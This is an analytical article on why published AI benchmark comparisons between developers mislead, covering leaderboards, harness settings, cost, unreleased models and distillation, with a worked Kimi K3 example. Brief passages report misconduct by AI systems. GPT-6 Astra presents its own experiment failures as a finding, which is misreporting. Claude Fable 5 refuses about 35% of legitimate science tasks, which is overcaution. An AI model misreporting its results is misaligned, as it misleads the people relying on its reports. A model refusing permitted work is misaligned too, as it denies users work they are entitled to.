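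LMArena points out that no human voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena. But that correlation was measured on models that had not been trained for this comparison, and it could be lower for models tuned to Arena-style questions. The result is good evidence that a developer can train a model for this kind of test without improving it much elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many rating points the training would add if real people voted.

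A simpler problem is that the model tested may not be the one released, as happened with Llama 4. Arena said in April 2025 that the Llama 4 Maverick on its site was a version Meta had customised for human preference. The downloadable version ranked far lower when Arena rated it. The first rating was accurate for the customised version, but anyone who used it to judge the downloadable one was relying on results from a different model. Arena says it has always published results only for publicly available models, but that policy did not prevent the mix-up. More votes would not have helped either, because they would only have made the customised version's rating more precise.

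Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without notice, while its official list of retired models had only 47 names. About 64% of these silently retired models were open. A retired model is no longer compared with new models, so its rating depends on old votes against a different field. This matters little for a comparison of two current leaders, but more when someone uses Arena's history to measure how far behind open models were.

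### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A company that announces a model can usually choose from dozens of benchmarks. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the gap between their scores varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one developer publishes only the half of the tests on which its model did better, that model will appear to lead by about 4 points on average. No individual score would look odd, and an outsider who repeated the published tests would get the same results.

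The clearest recent example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026. According to CAISI, the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report make the model look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek itself put its lag at three to six months. On CAISI's own suite, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI's results show where the difference comes from. They are in order of the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best model in the test:

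| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap to GPT-5.5 in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% | 6 |
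| FrontierScience | Science olympiad and research problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | 0 |

The gap is at least 33 points on three benchmarks, none of which were in DeepSeek's report, and at most 7 on the other six. On those six, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%, which fits the claim that they are about equally capable. On the other three, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 averages 56%. The same table can therefore support a lag of two months or a much longer one, depending on which benchmarks a reader includes.

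Some of the small gaps are weak evidence that DeepSeek is close to its competitors. Every model in the table scores above 90% on all three mathematics tests, so those tests could not have shown a large gap even if one existed. OpenAI dropped SWE-Bench Verified because it contains faulty and leaked tasks. FrontierScience is the best evidence in V4 Pro's favour, because scores in the seventies leave room for a stronger model to score much higher, and GPT-5.5 led by only 5 points.

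CAISI's overall estimate depends heavily on the three benchmarks with large gaps. CAISI weights its five fields equally, at 20% each. Among the nine tests in the table, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, which gets the full 20%, and PortBench gets half of the 20% for software engineering, so the three benchmarks have half the total weight. Their influence is even greater than that, because a mathematics problem that V4 Pro solves 96% of the time gives only about a sixth as much information about its ability as a puzzle it solves 46% of the time.

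### Whether CAISI's suite is a fair judge

CAISI belongs to the US government, which has an interest in showing that American models lead. CAISI's main protection against bias is that it committed to the benchmark suite before it saw the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. For example, it kept all three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

Fixing the list in advance doesn't make it neutral, however. CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models, and someone who knows where a company's models are weak can build a suite around those weaknesses without looking at the newest one. CAISI might also have chosen the fields for their importance to national security, not as a balanced sample of what people use AI for. Its report includes a chart that places DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside three from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. The chart is labeled accurately,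 but a reader who sees only the chart sees one selection by DeepSeek and one by CAISI, not the whole suite on which the eight-month estimate is based.

A second objection is that outsiders can't check the unpublished tests. CAISI built PortBench itself, and when it reported the results it had not yet published a detailed description. Nobody else can check it for faulty tasks or repeat the measurement. This objection applies less to ARC-AGI-2, because its private puzzles come from a separate nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, which also tests models. ARC Prize's *Results* list gives 61.3% for an August 2026 version of V4 Pro. In July, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.4%. Another organisation has therefore also measured a large gap on this benchmark, using later models.

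The third objection concerns test settings. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond result to rule out a faulty installation. This check is useful, but GPQA-Diamond consists of short questions, and a model that runs correctly on those can still score lower on long tasks if the agent software doesn't suit it. CAISI gave each model up to 1 million tokens per task on PortBench and the cybersecurity test, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, weighting tokens by its own formula. It says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of the prompt, the agent software and the token budget.

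If V4 Pro needs more tokens than its rivals to reach the same answer, the token limit could explain part of its gap on the two agent tests. CAISI could settle this by publishing scores at several token limits. But it lists no token limit for ARC-AGI-2, where the gap is 33 points. V4 Pro's cybersecurity score is also weaker evidence because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

Eight months is still better supported than two, because the two-month figure depends on benchmarks that DeepSeek picked, while CAISI could not adjust its list to the results. The eight-month figure also agrees with the WeirdML team's finding that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks. But it is an estimate for CAISI's five fields, and three tests account for most of it. Someone who wants a model for school mathematics or science questions would learn more from the six rows with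 small gaps.

### Choosing the test settings

CAISI tested every model with the same simple agent program. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, which company comes first depends on whether testers use a common program or one adapted to each company's models.

ARC Prize runs the test in two ways. Its standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must select what to write in visible notes and carry forward to later moves. The adapted setup uses the model developer's features for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, these features keep private reasoning from one move to the next and condense old parts of the conversation when it gets too long.

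| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Probably 97.7% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and those for the other models come mostly from Faisal. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 is from ARC Prize's list, which shows one score per model but not the setup used. That figure is probably an adapted score, because the list's figures for the other three models match their adapted scores.

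On the standard setup, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points, or about six of the test's 55 games. On the adapted setup, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points, or about one and a quarter games, which is too small a gap to mean much. ARC Prize publishes a single run per score, and with 55 games the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 16 points if the two models' failures are unrelated. Fable 5.2 is probably the better model on the standard setup, but the evidence is not conclusive. On the adapted setup, both models have essentially completed the test.

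Mixing the two columns produces much larger errors. The list shows OpenAI's score rising from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the first figure comes from the standard setup and the second from the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, the score rose to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar complaint about OpenAI's reliance on the 99.9% score at the GPT-6 launch. ("Harness" means the software around a model in a test.) ARC Prize had published both GPT-6 scores the same day.

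The same list has a score of 5.8% for a DeepSeek model from October. If that score comes from the standard setup, the American scores to compare it with are 70.3% and 81.2%, not 100%.

### Common settings or each company's own

The argument over these setups began in July 2026 with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at simple games and found that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

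OpenAI argues that its customers use these settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, so a test without them doesn't measure the product customers use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score.

The adapted score is more relevant to someone choosing a product, because the product includes the memory features. Comparing how well models reason without help requires testing them under the same conditions. But ARC Prize's standard interface discards private reasoning, so it favours models that put their plans into visible notes and penalises those trained to rely on private reasoning.

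ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra at different levels of reasoning effort point the same way:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The well-known 99.9% is the best of six scores from the adapted setup. Effort hardly matters there, and the other five scores were all at least 96.7%, so choosing the best made little difference. It makes a large difference with the standard setup, where the six scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%. In that setup, the model also did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the standard setup keeps. Each score is from one run, so the odd result could also be partly luck.

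OpenAI's July result is not a fair test of Sol against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which then held the record with 30.2%. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's score came from the private games with the standard setup. With the standard setup, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, so scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that ARC Prize had little time and tested Opus 5 only at high effort, at least one step below the maximum, so the two models' effort levels may also have differed.

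Software can raise the score much further. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a program that has a model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what has happened so far, and use the code to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games with Schema. The same model had scored 13.3% with the official software and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

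Part of Schema's result comes from retries. When Sol scored below 80 on a game, the researchers ran the game again at a higher effort and kept the better score. If a model wins a particular game half the time, a second try after each loss raises its success rate to 75% with no change in ability. Zeng and colleagues disclose this rule, and a user may well be able to retry a failed task too, but a score with retries should be compared with other scores with retries. In their result with Anthropic's models, Opus 4.8 played first, and a different model, Fable 5, replayed the games on which Opus 4.8 did badly.

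The model being tested can change during a test without the tester choosing it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, because it mistook science questions for risky requests about cybersecurity or biology. Claude Opus 4.8 took over partway through those tasks. The change was recorded in a separate log, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed it. The evaluators reported one comparison for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and another that included the mixed ones. The first measures Fable 5 only on tasks it did not refuse, which may be easier or harder than the rest, while the second measures the performance a customer would get.

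Spending limits are easier to overlook. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run on the private games, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in the table cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. If ARC Prize held other models to the limit, Astra had an advantage. A tester that publishes a cap should also disclose when it makes an exception.

### What a fair comparison discloses

ARC Prize publishes more than most testers, including its software, its settings for each model and recordings of the games. Few comparisons will meet every condition below. When information is missing, readers have reason to ask for it and to put less weight on a small gap until they have it.

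- The exact version of each model, and whether the public can use that version or only a similar one.
- The number of versions that the developer tested on this benchmark before choosing one, with all their scores. For a leaderboard with votes, this includes how many votes came in after the choice.
- Every benchmark the tester ran, including those it left out of the announcement, and whether it fixed the list before seeing results.
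- Who ran each test and what interest they have in the outcome. A table that combines a developer's own scores with an outsider's should mark which are which.
- The set of questions, since public and private parts of one benchmark can give different scores.
- The software around the model, with its tools and its way of handling memory, and whether every model used the same software or each used its developer's own.
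- The reasoning effort, the token budget and any limit on cost, with scores at more than one level if the order of the models could change.
- The number of attempts at each task and the rule for combining them. An average over five attempts and the best of five are different measurements.
- How many tasks a model refused, how the tester scored the refusals, and whether another model answered in its place.
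- At least one published score that the tester reproduced, preferably on the same kind of task as the one in dispute.

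## What published scores leave out: unreleased models, cost and real work

Even a comparison that discloses all of this covers only models that outsiders can test. People often use such comparisons to decide which developer leads, but a developer's best model may be weeks or months from release.

### Models that developers hold back

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Even then, only partners in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, according to Digital Applied (2026). Claude Fable 5, the first comparable Anthropic model available to the public, came out on 9 June. It scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, but these scores are only a rough guide because some of the benchmark's tasks are leaked or faulty.

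Suppose a rival had released an equally good model on 1 September. Its lag would depend on which date counts for Anthropic:

| Starting date | Event | Rival's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff begin using Mythos Preview | 189 days |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it | 147 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 84 days |

The first row is unfair to the rival, which had presumably also used its own model before releasing it. What matters is how much longer one company waits than the other:

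lag between developers = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are equally capable, Anthropic's delay was 105 days. If the rival waited 30 days to release its model, the developers were 84 + 105 − 30 = 159 days apart. If the rival also waited 105 days, the gap was 84 days, the same as between the release dates. If it waited 200 days, it had its model before Anthropic did.

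Mantell and Stewart's cybersecurity comparison put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind, dating Mythos Preview to April. Counting from 24 February would lengthen that gap by up to six weeks, minus however long Z.ai held back its own model.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra never got a public score. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the ECI with 169 points, one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, so GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol and might well have put OpenAI alone in first place.

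The published tie may therefore have understated what OpenAI could build, but not what it was willing to sell. A company with looser safety standards would have released the model and moved up the ranking. Release dates can also make one company look ahead when it isn't. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day and one spends two more months on safety tests, the other will seem to be two months ahead.

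Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model from what it has done. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic used one to write a computer-checkable version of a famous mathematical proof in 11 days. That shows that Anthropic had a model more capable than its public ones, but not how far ahead of its rivals it was, since nobody ran the rivals' unreleased models on the same project. Fable 5.2 later did the job in 30 hours with 1,000 agents working in parallel, so computing power explains some of the difference in speed.

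A released model can also be weaker than the version its developer has. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same core capabilities, according to Deutscher, but Fable 5.2 passes most research biology questions and many cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 has looser restrictions, and only selected researchers can use it. Fable 5.2's public scores in biology and cybersecurity, like Fable 5's on Agents' Last Exam, may therefore partly measure an older model.

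### Comparing models at equal cost

In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. It was also the most expensive of 73 models and the second slowest. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists an average cost of $26.54 and an average time of 44.1 minutes per task. The median time for comparable models was 12.9 minutes.

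Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by adding up what the model's tokens cost on each test, dividing by the number of tasks, and weighting the tests as in the index. List prices alone are a poor guide to this cost. Fable 5.2 wrote 275 million tokens during the tests but read 28.3 billion, about 103 per token written, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. The output cost $11,000 at $40 per million tokens. The input would have cost about $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million, but only about $4,500 if Anthropic's 98% discount for reused text had applied to all of it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, which reduces only part of the cost.

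A comparison at equal cost requires a score and a cost for each model at several effort settings. Here is an invented example:

| Effort | Model A: cost per task | Model A: score | Model B: cost per task | Model B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $2 | 48 | $1 | 50 |
| High | $8 | 56 | $4 | 57 |
| Maximum | $25 | 62 | $8 | 59 |

A leaderboard that shows only the best scores would put A ahead by 3 points, but B is ahead by 3 points for someone who can spend $8 per task. If A's score rises by the same amount each time its cost doubles, A needs about $14 per task to reach 59, so it leads only for people willing to spend more than that. At a fixed score of 57, B costs $4 per task and A costs about $10.

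Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails and found two with equal scores but different costs. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of 63 runs, but the full set cost $75 with Fable 5.1 ($1.29 per solved run) and $120 with Opus 5 ($2.07 per solved run).

In November, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Suppose a rival's model had scored 7 points below Astra at 30% of Astra's cost (again, invented numbers). Before Sol, the rival could say it offered most of the performance for much less money. After Sol, its model would still be 7 points behind, but it would cost about twice as much as OpenAI's alternative. Sol also makes small leads over Astra less important. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead in October would matter little to a buyer who could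 get Astra's score for about 15% of the price, unless Opus 5.5 was about as cheap as Sol.

Time is a separate constraint, and developers charge for speed. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that customers can run Fable 5.2 two and a half times as fast for double the price. A newer model can also score higher in less time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

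Comparing models at equal cost is the right way to choose a product, but it can hide a more expensive model's lead in capability. There are tasks a cheaper model can't do however many attempts it gets, and prices tend to fall later. Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes but worth using for very difficult, complex or long tasks. The best score at any price is the right measure of what AI can do at all.

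### Whether a lead carries over to work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong reports that none met the standard for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the ECI.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round of tests with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for an experiment so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a finding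 about the models it was testing.

This agrees with the ECI's ranking of the models, as far as 11 tasks can show. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were only three ECI points apart in October, and open-weight models did worse on both measures. But if a model's score varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 17 points, so one of the tied models could be well ahead. The 65% also doesn't measure how much of the work AI can do, because some requirements are much easier than others, and Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

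The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts their combined value at $144,000, or $600 per project on average. Human graders compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* presents this as a remedy for research benchmarks that test isolated skills. Scores have risen quickly:

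| Model | Score | Projects out of 240 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% | About 50 | Anthropic |
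| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% | About 50 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

Better agent software explains some of the rise. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety says it gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 stronger software than earlier models had. The last three results come from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, so the company with the winning model chose what to publish. Those results compare Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra.

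Still, the 20-point lead is far larger than its margin of error of about 8 points. It is also more consistent with the capability indices than it looks. In October, Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI and the other two models scored 169. A five-point ECI lead multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 on a benchmark like ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply with capability, and by 1.5 on one like WeirdML, where they rise more gradually. Fable 5.2's odds on the Remote Labor Index were about 2.6 times those of the other two, which is within that range. A modest lead on a general index can therefore double the number of projects a model finishes.

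GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers work in which its creators expect frontier models to be most valuable. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and AI research, and leaves out fields such as government and real estate. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the tasks. When GDPx launched on 1 November, Opus 5.5 led with 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%, and Gemini 4 Neon sixth with 10.1%.

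GDPx and the ECI have the same two models at the top, but the order of the two is unsettled. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by six tasks on GDPx, where the margin of error is about 7 points if the models' failures are unrelated, and the Artificial Analysis index puts Fable 5.2 first. Kan and colleagues describe both models as "decisively above" all others. The evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Carbon is good, but Fable 5.2's 5.5-point lead over Carbon is just within its margin of error.

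Safeguards also lower the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 by sometimes stopping them from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues published a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and OpenAI leads both it and the original.

Carbon's fifth place is a sharp contrast with its first place on Arena's text leaderboard. Kan and colleagues argue that online opinion mostly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, because few people give it problems hard enough to test its limits. But another test of professional work puts Carbon first. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, gives these results:

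| Model | Tasks passed | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 157 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 61 hours |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 177 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 80 hours |

The margin of error on the difference between two models is about 12 points, so all four are tied on score. The clearest difference is in running time. The models also used different agent software. Someone could cite this test to argue that Google leads at real work, or GDPx to argue the opposite, but neither test shows which company's model will do best in a particular job.

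### Distillation

A developer can raise its scores by distillation, which means sending many requests to a stronger model and training its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when they use a competitor's model without permission.

Suppose companies X and Y both have a model that scores 60. X reached that score by inventing a better training method, while Y trained on answers from X's model. A customer may find the two models equally useful. But X can apply its method to its next model, while Y has to wait for X's next release or find its own method. If Y relies on copying, its equal score is weak evidence that it could take the lead.

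But distillation doesn't rule that out. Y may improve the model further with its own methods or use it to speed up research. The real issue is how much a company can do without its competitor's outputs, and no benchmark measures that directly.

In the best-known accusation, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. The article includes no response from Moonshot. If Moonshot did have those chips, the extra computing power could explain part of K3's performance without any copying.

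The Decoder sees support for the first accusation in K3's uneven results, strong on general benchmarks but weak on developing cyberattacks. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests of that kind, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. The pattern is suggestive, but Moonshot could also have produced it by concentrating its own training on programming and general knowledge. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and K3 came out in July, so Moonshot had time for a final stage of training on Fable's answers but hardly enough to build the whole model from them.

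Later evidence also weakens the argument from cybersecurity. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's network attack tests. Anthropic's public models refuse to help with such attacks, so Moonshot can't easily have copied the ability from their answers. But attacking a network is a different skill from developing a new exploit, so the result doesn't fully answer The Decoder's point. Lambert's explanation, that Chinese developers later buy the same training environments as American developers, doesn't require distillation.

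Anthropic has tried to make distillation harder. The software engineer Osmani reports that Fable 5's safeguards screen for large-scale attempts and send suspicious requests to a more conservative Opus model, so anyone caught copying Fable would get weaker answers. The safeguards also catch harmless requests, including one of Osmani's for a clinical trial statistics calculator.

A company gives better evidence that it can advance the frontier when its model shows a new ability before any competitor's does, because there was no stronger model to copy. Kimi K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is not clear evidence of this, because the model appeared to have information about some of the benchmark's hidden requirements.

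## A worked example: had Kimi K3 caught up in July 2026?

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Within days Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Others looked at K3's scores and concluded that it was five months behind, or far behind.

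### The case that it had caught up

K3 entered Arena's front-end coding leaderboard, where people vote on web pages that models have built, in first place. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* lists its score as 1,678 points, compared with 1,634 for Claude Fable 5. The next day, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that K3 had come third on its Intelligence Index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks.

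Those rivals were very new when K3 launched. It came out 49 days after Opus 4.8, 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the most detailed analysis of K3's lag, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the blogger scaling01 (2026). A model that beats a seven-week-old flagship on most tests seems to be less than seven weeks behind.

Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. The gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* put it more strongly: "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone."

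Ranking companies instead of countries also favours Moonshot. In Interconnects, Lambert placed Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

### The case that it had not

Against Fable 5, K3 won on only 12 of the same 35 benchmarks, tied on one and lost on 22. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI concedes that the model "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users will notice the difference.

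A week after the launch, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AISI published a joint test of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test included ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks about exploiting known software flaws, and the 32-step simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The ExploitBench percentages below come from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), which gives more exact figures.

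| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, tasks taken to the most serious outcome | 0 of 41 | | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, attempts that reached the end | 1 of 10 | | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 also did poorly in advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, according to scaling01.

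### What people were claiming

"China has caught up" could mean that the best Chinese model equals the best American one, that it equals a recent American one, or that it leads at something. The July evidence supports the second and third meanings but contradicts the first, because K3 was behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, on most of Moonshot's list and in cyberattacks.

Another problem with the claim that the gap had collapsed from eight months to weeks is that the two estimates come from different tests. Axios's starting point of eight months was CAISI's April estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on tests in five fields. The evidence for "weeks" came from Arena and Artificial Analysis. CAISI's July assessment of K3 covered only cybersecurity, so it gave no general figure to compare with the eight months. Some of the apparent collapse therefore comes from switching to tests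 on which Chinese models do better.

### The gaps in meaningful units

K3's 44-point lead over Fable 5 on the front-end board corresponds to a win rate of 56.3%. That is modest, about the size of the American lead on Arena's text board in March, a gap that Stanford HAI called "effectively closed". K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 on the text board, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* notes that it ranked considerably lower there than in front-end coding.

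On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was three points behind Fable 5 and two behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm later revised the index, and although neither model had changed, K3's score fell to 44 and Sol's to 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

K3 had no official ECI score in July, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available benchmark results, compared with 160 for Fable 5. A 4.5-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 2.6 on ARC-AGI and 1.4 on WeirdML, going by the slopes Epoch AI gives for those benchmarks. That is a real difference in ability, though smaller than the difference in cyberattacks.

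Much of the excitement about K3 was about its low cost. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at $0.94 per task, about a third of Fable 5's $2.75. But GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and scored two points higher, so K3 was much better value than Anthropic's best model and roughly the same value as OpenAI's.

### Which gaps were larger than chance

The 44-point Arena lead was probably too large to be sampling error alone. Even if each model had only the 1,000 votes that Arena requires, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 30 points.

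K3's third place on the Artificial Analysis index is much less secure. In a later version of the index, the margin of error on the difference between two models' scores was about 4 points. If it was similar in July, K3 could have been level with Fable 5 or a little behind Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis described K3 as comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

K3's 12 wins in 35 comparisons with Fable 5 are fairly weak evidence that Fable 5 was ahead. If the two models were equally likely to win each comparison, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12 would occur about 12% of the time. Five of the tests also appear twice, once with tools and once without, so there are only 30 distinct tests. K3's 30 wins against Opus 4.8 are far too many to be explained by luck.

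On ExploitBench, the 44-point gap is more than twice the margin of error of at most about 19 points. Both scores are also in the range where a benchmark separates models well. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is within the margin of error, although K3 also got further on the simulated network. If the two models were equally able, one success against seven, with ten attempts each, would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

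CAISI and AISI called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. They also turned off the American models' safeguards. That is right for comparing what the models can do, but a customer using the public versions of those models would have got much less help with an attack than the scores suggest. The network also had no active defenders.

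### What Moonshot's list left out

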